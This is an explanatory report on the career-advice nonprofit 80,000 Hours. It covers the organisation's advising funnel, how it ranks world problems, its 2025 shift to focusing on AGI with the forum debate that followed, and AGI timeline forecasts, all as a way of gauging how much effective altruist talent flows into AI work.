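# 80,000 Hours career advising as a measure of effective altruist talent flowing to AI

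## What 80,000 Hours does and what would have to be measured

Effective altruism is a movement of people who use evidence and argument to find the ways of doing the most good, and then act on them. Some give a fixed part of their income to charity. Others choose careers in which they can do the most good, and must decide which problem to work on, such as global poverty, factory farming, pandemics, or the risks from artificial intelligence. 80,000 Hours is a British nonprofit that helps people choose careers this way. It has ranked risks from AI as the world's top problem since 2016, and in early 2025 it shifted most of its effort to them. It also publishes a lot of data about its users, which people often use to estimate how many effective altruists are moving into AI work.

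### The organisation

The founders of 80,000 Hours, Ben Todd and William MacAskill, were about to leave Oxford in 2011 and did not know what to do with their careers. According to the organisation's About page, they presented some early ideas in a lecture that February, and several people in the audience changed their career plans completely, while several asked them to start an organisation. It began as a part-time project and hired a full-time team in 2012. The name comes from working 40 hours a week, 50 weeks a year, for 40 years. The advice is free, and most of the organisation's funding comes from one foundation, Coefficient Giving.

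80,000 Hours became independent on 1 April 2025. It had been a project of Effective Ventures, an umbrella group that also housed the Centre for Effective Altruism and the giving pledge Giving What We Can. 80,000 Hours (2025) described two new British entities, a nonprofit company that runs the programmes and a registered charity that takes in donations and owns the intellectual property. It explained that advising someone who is considering a job at a for-profit firm is not clearly charitable work under British rules, so a charity alone would have had less freedom to do it.

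80,000 Hours grew from the equivalent of 14.7 full-time staff and contractors in 2020 to 36.8 in 2024, while its yearly costs rose from $3.15 million to $10.38 million, according to its review of 2023 to mid-2025. By early 2026 it had 50 staff, according to its *Half-year update*, including 15 in operations, the largest group, 12 in career services, seven on the podcast, six on the website and four on video.

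The website has a career guide, reviews of particular careers, and "problem profiles", articles that each assess one world problem and how to work on it. The podcast consists of long interviews, with 45 in 2024. The video programme began in 2025 and makes documentary-style films about AI. One of them had passed 10 million views by May 2026, when Koehler advertised new jobs on the team.

Career services works closer to the labour market, through advising, a job board and headhunting. Advisors hold one-on-one calls in which they discuss a person's plans, suggest next steps and make introductions. The job board published about 5,500 vacancies in 2024. The organisation dropped headhunting in 2021 and restarted it in 2023. De Santis explains in *80,000 Hours is hiring for 6 roles across our headhunting* that a hiring manager first describes the person wanted, an AI system then searches a database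 of more than 16,000 candidates, and a human headhunter refines the list.

### Why people use it as a gauge

A 2020 estimate by the research group Rethink Priorities, cited by the forum user EdoArad in the thread *What is the size of the EA community?*, put the number of active effective altruists at about 6,500 (90% interval 4,700 to 10,000), of whom about 2,315 were highly engaged. Effective altruism has no membership list, so nobody can look up where these people work. The next best source is an organisation that many of them have used, and 80,000 Hours is the obvious candidate.

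The best evidence for that comes from the EA Survey, which Rethink Priorities runs every year or two among people in the movement. 80,000 Hours reports that in the 2024 edition, 59% of respondents named it as important for their getting involved in effective altruism, more than named anything else. Asked what had most influenced their own ability to do good, 34% named it, second to personal connections. Respondents could choose as many answers as they liked, so each choice is fairly weak evidence. Some had also reached the survey through 80,000 Hours, and excluding them lowers the 59% to about 53%, which is still the highest share.

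People have drawn conclusions about AI from the organisation's results for years. *Cause profile building an effective altruism community*, an introductory article on the movement's main website, credits 80,000 Hours with helping hundreds of people change their career plans, and adds that this directed more talent towards research into risks from AI.

The 59% is the share of effective altruists whom 80,000 Hours influenced. Estimating the number of effective altruists from the organisation's user numbers would instead require the share of its users who are effective altruists, which must be tiny. If the movement has 6,500 active members, as estimated, 59% of them is about 3,800 people, or roughly one in 2,600 of the website's more than 10 million readers. If the movement has doubled since 2020, the share is still only one in 1,300. It is surely much higher among people who apply for advice,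 but the published totals do not give it.

80,000 Hours (2026) describes its target audience as able, altruistic English-speaking students and professionals, typically aged 18 to 45, and states that its current audience is "much wider than the EA community". In a set of answers about its relationship with effective altruism, the organisation explained that it follows its own best guesses about which problems matter most. These lead it to put more weight on existential risks (threats to humanity's survival or long-run future) than it would if it tried to reflect what effective altruists as a group believe. A change in its advice is therefore weak evidence that effective altruists have changed their views, and even weaker evidence that they have changed jobs.

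### Stock, flow, share and cause

"How much effective altruist talent is going into AI?" can mean at least four things. It can mean the stock, which is the number of effective altruists working on AI at a given time, or the flow, which is the number who start that work over a period, usually a year. It can also mean either number as a share of the movement, since 200 people are half of a movement of 400 but 2% of a movement of 10,000. Finally, it can mean the number of people in the flow who would not have gone into AI without 80,000 Hours' advice.

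An example with invented numbers shows how far apart these can be. Suppose there are 1,000 effective altruists with jobs, and 180 of them work on AI. Over one year 100 newcomers arrive, 50 of whom choose AI, and nobody leaves or switches. AI has taken 50% of the flow. Its share of the stock has gone from 18% to

(180 + 50) / (1,000 + 100) = 230 / 1,100 ≈ 21%.

AI's new share of the stock is a weighted average of the old 18% and the newcomers' 50%, with newcomers making up only one eleventh of the weight. If every later year repeats the first, that share will take 22 years to reach 40% and will never quite reach 50%. So a report that half of new effective altruists choose AI and a report that about a fifth of all effective altruists work on it may both be right for the same year.

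In real movements, people also switch problems. If 30 of the 820 who worked on other problems move to AI in that same year, the AI stock rises to 260 and the share to about 24%, even though the number of newcomers hasn't changed. Switching matters for 80,000 Hours in particular because much of a career advisor's work is helping people who already have jobs change direction. People also leave the movement. Someone who keeps an AI job but stops thinking of herself as an effective altruist reduces the stock of effective altruists in AI by one but doesn't change the size of the AI field.

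If 20 of the 50 newcomers who chose AI spoke to an advisor first, and 15 of those 20 would have gone into AI anyway, the advice caused five people to enter the field. An annual report could truthfully give the figure 20, and a survey of newcomers could truthfully give 50, but neither figure would show how many people entered because of the advice. That requires a comparison with what would have happened without it (the counterfactual), which nobody observes. In practice, the evidence for the counterfactual is mostly what advised people believe they would have done.

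If employers would otherwise have filled three of the five posts with other qualified people, the AI field gained two workers, plus however much better those three were than the next-best candidates. The number of effective altruists in the field may still have risen by five, if the people who would otherwise have been hired were not effective altruists. The right figure depends on whether the question is about the movement or the field.

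80,000 Hours' counts also overlap only partly with the flow of effective altruists into AI, because people can join the AI safety field, meaning paid work intended to reduce severe risks from AI, without belonging to the movement. For example, a software engineer who has never heard of effective altruism might get a job in the field through the organisation's job board. The counts include people like her, who are not part of the flow. They also miss some people who are, such as a committed effective altruist who gets a similar job through a university friend and appears in none of 80,000 Hours' records.

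Even the total inflow to effective altruism is hard to measure. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Building sustainable momentum* reports that the number of people engaging with the centre's programmes grew by 20–25% in 2025, after moderate declines in 2023 and 2024, but this number includes long-standing members as well as new ones. Visits to the 80,000 Hours website fell in 2025, for reasons that have more to do with marketing than with people's interest in doing good.

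### From reader to worker

Several steps separate a first visit to the 80,000 Hours website from a career in AI safety, and the organization has published at least one indicator for each.

| Step | Indicator | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| Visit | Website visits | 6.6 million in 2024 |
| Application | Applications for advising | 9,444 in 2024 |
| Call | Advising calls held | 1,317 in 2024 |
| Changed plan | People who report a significant change of career plan | Over 3,000 since the founding |
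| Job | Known placements, meaning jobs and similar positions found through a service | Partial counts |
| Years of work | Estimates from case studies of individuals | Occasional |

In 2024, 80,000 Hours had about 700 website visits for every advising application and seven applications for every call. These ratios count events, so they don't give the odds that a given person moves to the next step, since one reader may visit fifty times. Many people also go straight from an article or a job listing to a new job without speaking to an advisor.

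Visits are the largest number and the least informative. They depend heavily on advertising. 80,000 Hours spent about $3 million on marketing in 2024, then cut back after an internal analysis led it to conclude that its paid advertisements were not attracting its most promising users cheaply enough. It says this cutback was the main cause of the fall in visits in 2025. Most readers were also never going to change jobs. In the newsletter piece *Feel powerless about AI risk?*, Wiblin (2026) tells readers that most people cannot switch to working on AI risk full time, and suggests other things they can do.

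Applications are a better sign of interest, because filling in a form takes some effort. 80,000 Hours counted 909 of them in 2020 and 9,444 in 2024. But the total covers every problem the applicants might want to work on, and it too responds to marketing. Calls rose from 284 in 2020 to 1,507 in 2023, then fell by 13% to 1,317 in 2024, even though applications rose by 19% that year. The number of calls mostly reflects how many advisors there are and how selective they choose to be, so interest in AI careers could double without increasing it. The organisation names staffing as the main limit on the service, and at the end of 2025 it had four advisors, who planned to hold roughly 300 calls between them in the following quarter.

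Changed plans are the first evidence about careers, but they concern only intentions. 80,000 Hours' *New definition of a significant plan change* counts a case when someone tells the organisation that it caused them to change the path they intend to pursue, in a way they think increases their lifetime impact. The organisation left it to a separate, less frequent evaluation to judge whether the change was an improvement and whether another group would have brought it about anyway.

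Placements are a closer measure of talent flow, because the person has taken a position. But they are recorded only when someone reports them, and they can include fellowships and volunteer projects as well as jobs.

Career changes also take time. In the discussion of the 80,000 Hours review of 2021 and 2022, staff said that people made an important career change about two years, on average, after first hearing of the organisation. 80,000 Hours recorded a rise of about 62% in website visits in 2022. Given the two-year average, any career changes among people who first came across it that year would show up around 2024. A jump in placements in any one year may therefore be due in good part to what people read and heard well before then.

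In the same discussion Brenton Mayer, who had been responsible for measuring the organisation's impact, wrote that he had not found a single number strong enough to rely on as the end point of a funnel, as a business uses revenue, although it would be natural to picture one. The nearest candidate, an estimate of the valuable working years added to top problems, took hundreds of hours to put together, lagged by years and captured only a small part of the effect. The public reviews have meanwhile shrunk from 109 pages for 2019 to 42 for 2020 and 14, plus appendices, for 2021 and 2022 combined. On its *Organisational reviews* page, 80,000 Hours now promises brief updates every six months. Visits and calls are easy to count and fit into such updates, but finding out whether someone who took an AI policy job in 2024 is still in the field in 2030 requires contacting them again.

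## The ranking of world problems, 2011 to 2026

Visits, applications and calls count the people who use 80,000 Hours, whichever problem they go on to work on. 80,000 Hours gives its view of what they should work on in a ranked list of the world's most pressing problems, and AI has been at the top of that list since 2016. Whether this is a sign that people have been moving into AI depends on how 80,000 Hours makes the list and what a high place on it means.

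### How 80,000 Hours compares problems

The aim is to estimate how much good one more person would do by working on a problem. That is hard to estimate in one go, so 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* breaks it into three ratios. Write G for the good done, S for the percentage of the problem solved, R for the percentage by which resources grow, and P for the number of people added. Then scale is G/S, solvability is S/R and neglectedness is R/P. In the product of the three, S and R cancel:

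G/S × S/R × R/P = G/P,

which is the good done per extra person.

Scale is how much better the world would be if the problem went away. Solvability is the share of the remaining problem that a doubling of effort would solve. Neglectedness is how much one more person would add in proportion to the existing effort. One newcomer increases the workforce of a ten-person field by 10%, but that of a 10,000-person field by only 0.01%. People tend to take the best opportunities first, so 80,000 Hours expects newcomers to a crowded field to achieve less.

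The factors vary so much between problems that 80,000 Hours scores them on a logarithmic scale, on which two points mean a factor of ten. For example, a problem with $100 million of yearly spending gets 6 points for neglectedness, and one with $10 million gets 8. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so a problem's total is the sum of its three scores. If one problem's total is d points higher than another's, an extra person working on it does 10^(d/2) times as much good.

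Effective Altruism Concepts, a reference site on the movement's ideas, gives the results for 2016. 80,000 Hours scored ten areas, with risks from AI highest and health in developing countries lowest, and concluded that AI was over a thousand times more promising. That means

10^(d/2) > 1,000 = 10^3, so d/2 > 3 and d > 6.

AI's total was therefore more than six points higher.

Published figures show roughly where such a gap comes from. In an early version of the AI profile, Wiblin gave the scores and the estimates behind them: a 1–10% chance of a serious catastrophe within 100 years, $10 million of yearly funding, and a risk that would fall by about 1% if effort doubled. 80,000 Hours' *Global health* now gives estimates, but no scores, for health in poor countries. It puts the damage from easily preventable diseases in the least developed countries and India at 200–500 million years of healthy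 life a year, and current spending at about $300 billion. Under the same scoring system, these estimates give about 13 points for scale and none for neglectedness. The maximum for solvability is 8, the score for a problem that doubling effort would solve completely.

| Problem | Scale | Neglectedness | Solvability | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI, as Wiblin scored it | 15 | 8 | 4 | 27 |
| Global health, worked out from the profile | About 13 | 0 | At most 8 | At most 21 |

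Even on that very generous assumption about solvability, global health is six points behind AI. If doubling the effort would solve only 10% of the problem, the gap is eight points, or a factor of 10,000. AI leads by only about two points on scale and by eight on neglectedness, though global health's higher solvability score offsets some of that lead. The forum essay *against neglectedness* argues that 80,000 Hours gives neglectedness too much weight. If that is right, AI's lead over global health could be much smaller.

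80,000 Hours does not believe that the real differences between problems are as large as the 10,000-fold differences its totals imply, partly because a very high score may just reflect a mistake. It is reasonably confident in the order of two problems only when their totals are at least four points apart, which is a factor of 100. It also warns that narrowly defined problems tend to score better than broad ones. For instance, malaria looks more pressing than global health because it is one of the most promising parts of global health.

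The scores also depend on values. The scale treats a 1% reduction in the risk of extinction as equal to saving a billion years of healthy life every year, and someone who cares less about future generations would reject that equivalence. In the notes to its current list, 80,000 Hours accepts that AI would stand out less for people who reject its views on future generations, on extreme risks and on how soon AGI (AI that matches or exceeds people at most tasks) might arrive. Factory farming and global health would then move up, and if those people also gave no weight to animals, global health might come first. But 80,000 Hours thinks AI could plausibly stay near the top for someone who cares only about people alive today, provided they expect AGI by about 2030.

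### From global health to AI

In *A 15-year search for the world's most pressing problem*, Todd recalls that the organisation first focused on global health. The philosopher Toby Ord had introduced him to data in which the best health treatments did about 60 times as much good per dollar as the median one (a later correction lowered the figure for the top treatment). Todd and his colleagues then looked for even larger or more neglected problems, which led them to factory farming, then future generations, then existential risks.

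Global health was no longer ranked first by the time 80,000 Hours began scoring problems. Its *Which cause is most effective?*, which predates the 2016 ranking, gave 11 causes ratings out of five for importance, tractability and uncrowdedness. Research into which problems to prioritise and the promotion of effective altruism tied for the best ratings. 80,000 Hours acknowledged that it might be biased, since it promoted effective altruism itself and its parent charity supported both causes. Global catastrophic risks came third and global health sixth. AI had no entry of its own and appeared only as one of several new technologies that might cause a catastrophe.

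In 2016 AI ranked first. 80,000 Hours "recommended" only AI and the two areas that had previously led the ranking, and it "sometimes recommended" the other seven. According to *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)*, a chapter of its 2026 career guide, 80,000 Hours wrote in 2016 that AI would probably be the most transformative technology of its readers' lifetimes.

The next large changes that 80,000 Hours explained in detail came in October 2024 and mostly concerned problems other than AI. *Updates to our problem rankings of factory farming, climate change, and more* moved factory farming into the top group, roughly level with the risks from nuclear weapons but still below AI. The reasons were that at least 1.6 trillion animals are killed each year, only about $410 million a year is spent on the problem, and new research had made it harder to dismiss the animals' capacity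 to suffer.

Climate change, by contrast, moved down to a group called "other pressing problems", which also contained global health. 80,000 Hours noted that the latest estimate of yearly climate finance was $1.265 trillion, almost double the $640 billion it had cited in 2022. On the old scoring scale, a doubling of spending lowers a problem's score by only 0.6 of a point, so the extra money alone would hardly justify the move. It also cited a fall in the warming expected by 2100 under current policies, from about 3.9°C to 2.7°C, and its view that climate change is much less likely than AI, pandemics or nuclear war to cause human extinction.

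In the same update, 80,000 Hours created a category of "emerging challenges" for problems with few jobs and no established field, such as the moral status of digital minds. It said AI safety had been in this position about a decade earlier.

In June 2025 the list changed again, this time mainly to cover more of the problems that advanced AI might cause, in line with the organisation's new strategy. 80,000 Hours' *Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems* describes several changes:

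- AI-enabled power grabs, in which a small group uses AI to seize control of a country or more, became a new entry near the top. This covered similar ground to an older entry on "stable totalitarianism", which had been an emerging challenge.
- The "meta" problems came off the list. These were building effective altruism, improving institutional decision-making and global priorities research, and 80,000 Hours said that it still considered them very important but found them hard to rank against the problems they help people solve.
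- Nuclear weapons lost their separate place and became part of great power conflict.
- A single ranking replaced the separate groups.

80,000 Hours later replaced the entry on power grabs with a broader one on extreme power concentration. Rose Hadshar's profile of that problem appeared among 80,000 Hours' *Narrations* in December 2025. Small Wars Journal's *What Are the Most Pressing World Problems?* (2026) reproduced the whole list on 22 January. Power-seeking AI systems came first, followed by extreme power concentration and engineered pandemics. The emerging challenges shared fourth place. Great power conflict was fifth, followed by factory farming, wild animal suffering, global health and climate change.

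By the middle of the year, the menu on the 80,000 Hours website showed seven "core problems". They were the same as these and in the same order, except that emerging challenges and wild animal suffering were missing. Under "emerging priorities", the menu listed the moral status of digital minds, gradual disempowerment (people slowly ceding control to AI), risks of suffering on a vast scale, AI-enhanced decision-making, space governance and catastrophic misuse of AI.

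The lower places on the list may be less reliable than they used to be. 80,000 Hours has not actively investigated problems unrelated to advanced AI since 2025, and it warns that its views on them are unlikely to stay current. If factory farming is still sixth in 2028, that may only be because 80,000 Hours has not reassessed it.

### Does the order follow from the ratings?

Users of the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site, have questioned how 80,000 Hours turns its ratings into a ranking. OmariZi compared three profiles from a time when AI ranked first, nuclear security second and factory farming lower down. The summaries rated both nuclear security and factory farming as "large" in impact, and factory farming as more neglected and at least as tractable. On those ratings alone, factory farming should have ranked higher than nuclear security.

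An 80,000 Hours staff member answered that the ranking was partly a judgement call, and that the numerical scores were more informative than the verbal ratings. AI and factory farming had similar scores for neglectedness and solvability, but the organisation considered the scale of the AI problem 100 to 1,000 times larger, mainly because of its possible effects on the very long-run future. That is a gap of four to six points, which is enough to explain why AI ranked above factory farming, but not why nuclear security did. In October 2024, 80,000 Hours placed nuclear security and factory farming roughly level, which was closer to what the published ratings had implied.

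The ratings did not determine the order on the earliest scored list either. Research policy came fourth with a total of 9.5 points, ahead of factory farming and global health, which had 10 each. 80,000 Hours had warned readers that the numbers did not correspond to any scale and that they should not read too much into the order, so this is not quite an error, but it suggests that 80,000 Hours had a view about the order that the numbers did not fully capture.

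Arden Koehler, then the website director, gave the fullest account of the process in another forum thread, before the October 2024 changes. 80,000 Hours surveyed its staff and outside advisers on their own rankings and discussed the results internally, but it did not publish the surveys or combine them by a vote or formula. Koehler made the final decision as the "point person". She acknowledged that this gave her own views an outsized influence, although she tried to produce a list that the whole organisation could stand behind. 80,000 Hours had stopped publishing numerical scores because they suggested more precision than it had, and because its views were not really based on the rough calculations behind them. The three factors still mattered a great deal to the ranking.

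The user who had asked for the explanation suggested combining opinions with a formal method, as some forecasting groups do, or publishing separate rankings for different goals, such as improving welfare in the next few decades and reducing the risk of extinction this century. Koehler was unsure that a new scoring model would be the best use of a two-person research staff. Another commenter, a university teacher, was reluctant to send students to 80,000 Hours if they did not share its focus on the long-run future, and asked how much the list reflected the judgement of a few people.

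The ranking seems to reflect earlier judgements to a considerable degree, not only those of whoever is in charge at the time. Koehler explained that she started from the previous list and adjusted it in response to new evidence. This is a sensible way to run a ranking, but because each list was partly based on the one before, AI's ten years in first place are not ten independent findings that AI is the most pressing problem.

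The choice of advisers also affects how well the list reflects opinion among effective altruists. 80,000 Hours regularly consulted subject experts and generalists who shared its values. A commenter noted that the six advisers named on its website all had close links to effective altruism and longtermism, the view that helping future generations should be a key moral priority. Koehler replied that there were many others the site did not name. Without the surveys, outsiders cannot check how closely the advisers' views match those of the wider movement.

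### What the ranking can show about talent

The list ranks problems by how much good one more worker would do on each, given what everyone else is already doing. It doesn't show how people should be divided between problems, let alone how they are divided now.

Suppose 1,100 people work on two problems, A and B, and A is ten times as important once scale and solvability are both taken into account. 80,000 Hours thinks that the benefits of extra work most likely grow with the logarithm of the resources in a field. If so, the value of one more person is proportional to a problem's importance divided by the number of people already working on it. A then ranks first whenever

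10 / (people on A) > 1 / (people on B),

which is true as long as A has fewer than 1,000 of the 1,100 people. Its rank is the same with 100 people as with 900. If more than 1,000 people work on A, it drops to second place, even though it now has over 90% of the workforce.

A measure of talent should rise as more people work on a problem, but if the problem's rank responds at all, it should fall, because the problem is less neglected. Wiblin's score of 8 for the neglectedness of AI assumed $10 million of yearly funding, and at $1 billion the score would be 4. 80,000 Hours says that if working on the problems on its list were common sense, it would have to rank them lower. Climate change lost its place in 2024 partly because so much money had gone into it.

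80,000 Hours aims for a majority of the people who engage with its advice to "shoot for" one of the top problems on its list, which now runs from power-seeking AI to climate change. It does not want all of them to work on the problem ranked first, and it could meet its aim with most of its users in AI or with hardly any. It gives several reasons for spreading people across problems. A field can run out of good opportunities if too many people enter at once, and people who explore a new problem may find something that others can build on. Personal fit can matter even more, since someone might have 100 times as much impact in a job that suits them better, which could outweigh a large difference between problems.

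AI's rank has also been constant for too long to track changes in the flow of talent. 80,000 Hours ranked it first in 2016, when by its own account the field had until recently had few jobs or organisations, and ranks it first in 2026, when it estimates that about 1,000 people work on AI alignment and control alone. AI's rank would be the same whether the flow of people into the field rose steadily over that decade or jumped and then fell back. The old scores could at least have shown whether AI's lead was growing or shrinking. 80,000 Hours described AI-related issues in May 2026 as the most pressing "by a considerable margin", but it no longer puts a number on that margin.

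AI's share of the listed problems rose from 10% in 2016 to 46% in 2026. One of the ten areas in the 2016 ranking was about AI. In January 2026 it was two of nine, if extreme power concentration counts as an AI problem. In the website's menu a few months later it was six of 13, if digital minds, gradual disempowerment, AI-enhanced decision-making and AI misuse count as well. Some of the increase reflects a real shift in the organisation's attention, but much of it comes from dividing one broad problem into several narrower ones.

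Removing entries has a similar effect. If 80,000 Hours had taken its two "meta" areas off the 2016 list, AI's share would have immediately risen from one in ten to one in eight. Sorting workers by the list's headings would create the same difficulty. A researcher who studied stable totalitarianism in the same job throughout 2025 would have been counted under an emerging challenge at the start of the year and under the second-ranked problem, by then largely about AI, at the end.

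## The 2025 decision to concentrate on transformative AI

AI had topped the list for nine years before 80,000 Hours reorganised its own work around it. Bowerman (2025) announced the change on the Effective Altruism Forum on 20 March, in *80,000 Hours is shifting its strategic approach to focus more on AGI*. The organisation would put its "proactive effort" into helping people work on a safe transition to a world with AGI, while keeping its existing material on other problems online. A nearly identical announcement followed on its website in April.

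### The reasons

Niel Bowerman, chief executive since January 2024, argued that AI companies could plausibly develop AGI by 2030, much sooner than most of his colleagues would have predicted five years earlier. He thought the risks were significant and people had done fairly little to reduce them. He also thought there was still time to influence the technology before laws and norms settled, and that 80,000 Hours could help more people do so.

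The staff mostly used "AGI" to mean what researchers at Google DeepMind call "competent AGI", a system that does at least as well as half of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. Bowerman gave this definition in the comments after the forum user David Mathers objected to his use of a forecast from the prediction site Metaculus as evidence. Mathers pointed out that an AI system could meet the forecast's criteria, which included some benchmarks and assembling a model car, without being able to replace an office worker. Bowerman agreed the forecast was a mediocre proxy and said he had included it to show how far expectations had moved. According to his colleague Cody Fenwick, the forecast date had been about 2056–2058 in March 2022; three years later it was 2030.

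80,000 Hours kept its general aim and left AI at the top of its list. The job board would continue to list jobs unrelated to AI, and the career guide would remain a general one. Bowerman would judge new work by how much it would help AI go well, which could still include parts of biosecurity and nuclear security. But 80,000 Hours would do little or no research into careers unrelated to AI, and would do less to build the effective altruism movement. Bowerman encouraged other people to set up advice services for the fields it was leaving, and wrote that not everyone who wanted to maximise their impact should work on AI.

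### What changed in each programme

On 4 April, Bowerman added tentative plans for each programme. Some had much further to move than others.

On its website, 80,000 Hours stopped writing new articles on topics unrelated to AI, opened a section on AI careers, and published an article on the case for expecting AGI by 2030. It also revised its problem list in June 2025 as part of the same effort. New visitors still went first to the career guide, though Bowerman thought the guide might bring up AI sooner and that people who arrived with an interest in AI might get their own route through the site. By September 2026, the AI section, *How to use your career to mitigate AI risk*, was second in the main menu, after the career guide. The menu of career reviews began with AI-focused paths such as governance, technical research and security, but the profiles of factory farming, global health and climate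 change were still easy to find.

Bowerman planned to raise the share of podcast episodes about AI from about 40%, the average over the previous two years, to about 80%. Luisa Rodriguez, one of the hosts, counted about 12 AI episodes among the 38 released in 2024 (32%) and said that this did not match the urgency the team felt. She expected episodes on subjects such as invertebrate welfare and global health to continue, but less often. The team later hired two new hosts, and 80,000 Hours chose its director of advising to run the podcast.

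The video programme was new, so it could concentrate on AI from the start. Its channel, AI in Context, launched in July 2025 with a 34-minute film about *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress. The film got over three million views within a month. By September, people had spent more than twice as many hours with 80,000 Hours' content as in all of 2024, mostly because of video.

For several years, advising had favoured people interested in AI, and Bowerman expected the mix of advisees to change little. His colleague Huon Porteous said that advisors would still speak to people considering any of the top problems, including animal welfare, but would set a higher bar for those not mainly interested in AI. In its September 2025 review, 80,000 Hours reported that a higher bar had reduced calls by about 20%. Advisors had also started to approach talented people who could soon contribute to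 AI safety, instead of waiting for them to apply.

It is unclear what the 20% refers to, because in the same review 80,000 Hours expected to hold around 1,400 calls in 2025, more than the 1,317 it held in 2024. Perhaps it meant 20% fewer calls than advisors would have held under the old bar. 80,000 Hours planned roughly 300 calls for the first quarter of 2026, which does suggest a decline. At that rate it would hold 1,200 in a year, 9% fewer than in 2024 and 20% fewer than in 2023.

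Job board staff shifted their time towards AI and related fields. For global health, climate change and animal welfare, they automated more of the selection and relied more on outside evaluators such as GiveWell, which recommends charities. 80,000 Hours acknowledged that it might now miss jobs at less established organisations in those areas. Conor Barnes, who works on the board, began to highlight the AI roles he considered most important and to test new ways of sorting the listings. He interpreted the new focus broadly, counting biosecurity, nuclear security and work on building effective altruism as relevant to a world in which AGI might arrive soon.

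Headhunting hardly needed to change, because its small team had worked mainly on AI since the service restarted. The marketing team experimented with reaching what it called "AI-first" audiences, people who would come to 80,000 Hours through an interest in AI.

The career guide kept its broad scope partly for practical reasons. 80,000 Hours had decided in 2024 to publish it with Penguin Random House, and the text was nearly ready by the time of the announcement. Bowerman also expected a book to reach more people and get them thinking about the impact of their careers, which would help the AI work too. The edition scheduled for late May 2026 keeps the focus on fulfilling, high-impact careers but adds two chapters on AI, covering its effects on the job market and the argument that it is society's most pressing issue.

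### Objections and replies

The announcement drew about a hundred comments. Many people supported it, including some who worked on AI safety, but several of the most popular comments were critical.

In one of the most popular objections, Rockwell said that effective altruism was losing a career adviser that covered many problems and had taken 13 years to build. Rockwell was excited about the new direction but wanted it to have a separate name, and wanted at least a small version of the old 80,000 Hours to continue alongside it. Fenwick replied that the staff had considered a separate website and might still create one, but that the main question was how to use the people and the site they already had. Koehler leaned towards changing the existing site because a second one would need time to find an audience. She also thought 80,000 Hours should be open on its site about how soon AGI might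 arrive, because it claimed to tell people what they needed to know for a high-impact career.

Jakob Lohmar argued that 80,000 Hours should keep its old model because effective altruism should have an organisation that gives career advice across problems, and 80,000 Hours is the best candidate. The forum user Jason answered that the same argument works for AI, since there should also be an organisation that gives excellent advice on AI careers right now, and 80,000 Hours may be the only one that can do so quickly. Jason thought the choice depended on which gap others could fill more easily. Two smaller advisers, Probably Good and Animal Advocacy Careers, already covered other problems, and Probably Good had just announced that it was restarting its advising. But the head of the Centre for Effective Altruism said his organisation could not take on career advice for now, so the gap in general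 advice would probably take some time to fill.

The loss was most immediate for university groups. Noah Birnbaum, an organiser at the University of Chicago, said that his group asked everyone who finished its introductory course to apply for advice from 80,000 Hours, but would probably stop. Chana Messinger, the head of video, replied that people could at least now choose knowingly whether to hear the case for AI. Neel Nanda, another commenter, also preferred this to 80,000 Hours only appearing open. Jess Binksmith of 80,000 Hours suggested that organisers offer students several advice services and explain what each might overlook.

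Other critics worried that fewer people would become involved in effective altruism. Håkon Harnes noted that people often start with global health or animal welfare and only later become interested in AI. Romain Barbe found 80,000 Hours while looking into how to do good with his career, and only later came to see existential risk as a top priority. He said he would probably have skipped a site about AI. He later managed the French translation of the career guide, and the largest share of his donations in the previous year went to AI. If there are many people like him, a narrower site could eventually reduce the number of people working on AI too.

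Staff largely accepted that the change might have this drawback. Messinger called it "definitely a hit", though one she thought worth taking. Koehler expected to lose some of the old audience but hoped to attract others, such as older people and people moved by urgency. Nick Laing asked how the change could be good for recruitment. Bowerman replied that the purpose of 80,000 Hours was to help solve the most pressing problems, not to bring people into effective altruism. Laing answered that the organisation was a major way in, whether or not that was its purpose.

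Harnes also asked what would happen to the organisation's credibility if AI stalled at an impressive level without transforming society. Koehler agreed that its reputation might suffer. She wrote that this would be bad for its impact but better for the world, and that she would still be glad to have stated its uncertain views openly. Siebe Rozendal pointed out that 80,000 Hours' reputation would also improve if it turned out to be right.

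Geoffrey Miller criticised the decision from the opposite direction. He saw no credible way for AGI to go well, and thought 80,000 Hours had already done harm by encouraging young effective altruists to join AI companies. He thought it should campaign for an end to AGI development. Koehler was more hopeful than Miller about AGI but less so about a worldwide halt, although she said working out how a pause could function would fit the new strategy. If Miller is right, some of the jobs that 80,000 Hours counts as successes have made the problem worse.

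The lack of consultation troubled people who were otherwise open to the change. Ben Plaut, an AI safety researcher, found it odd that one organisation's staff should make a decision likely to affect the whole movement. In *The recent pivot by 80 000 hours to focus on AI*, a young group organiser writing as BiologyTranslated (2025) wanted advance warning so that other advisers could prepare. Staff answered neither of them directly. Messinger wrote elsewhere in the thread that 80,000 Hours had been talking about the issue for more than a year, and Fenwick said the organisation had published its strategy partly so that others could plan around it. Staff were more apologetic about tone. After Laing complained that the announcement barely acknowledged the people it would hurt, Bowerman said he wished he had done more to soften the blow.

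The last request was that 80,000 Hours state publicly what would make it change course. A user called untanglerfish suggested that it promise to return to its broader focus if AI investment fell below a stated amount, or if AI had not reached a stated benchmark by 2030. Bowerman had written in the announcement that the organisation planned to identify signs that the strategy was going wrong. Another user asked when it would do so, whether it would publish the signs, and how likely it thought the decision was to be a mistake. No staff member replied to either comment. In 2026 the website still contained the original promise to identify such signs but did not list any.

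### How the timing premise has held up

80,000 Hours has since become slightly more cautious about when AGI will arrive. Its website announcement, *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI*, used the phrase "AGI by 2030" through January 2026, then replaced it with "within the next decade". In a note, the organisation explains that it still finds AGI by 2030 plausible but considers arrival between 2030 and 2035 more likely, and it gives neither period a probability above 50%.

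Forecasts by the AI Futures Project, the group that wrote *AI 2027*, then moved the other way. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported in April that Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group's forecasts became slightly earlier again in August and changed sharply in November. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts that an AI researcher that a company would prefer to the best human research team will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. It also gives a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

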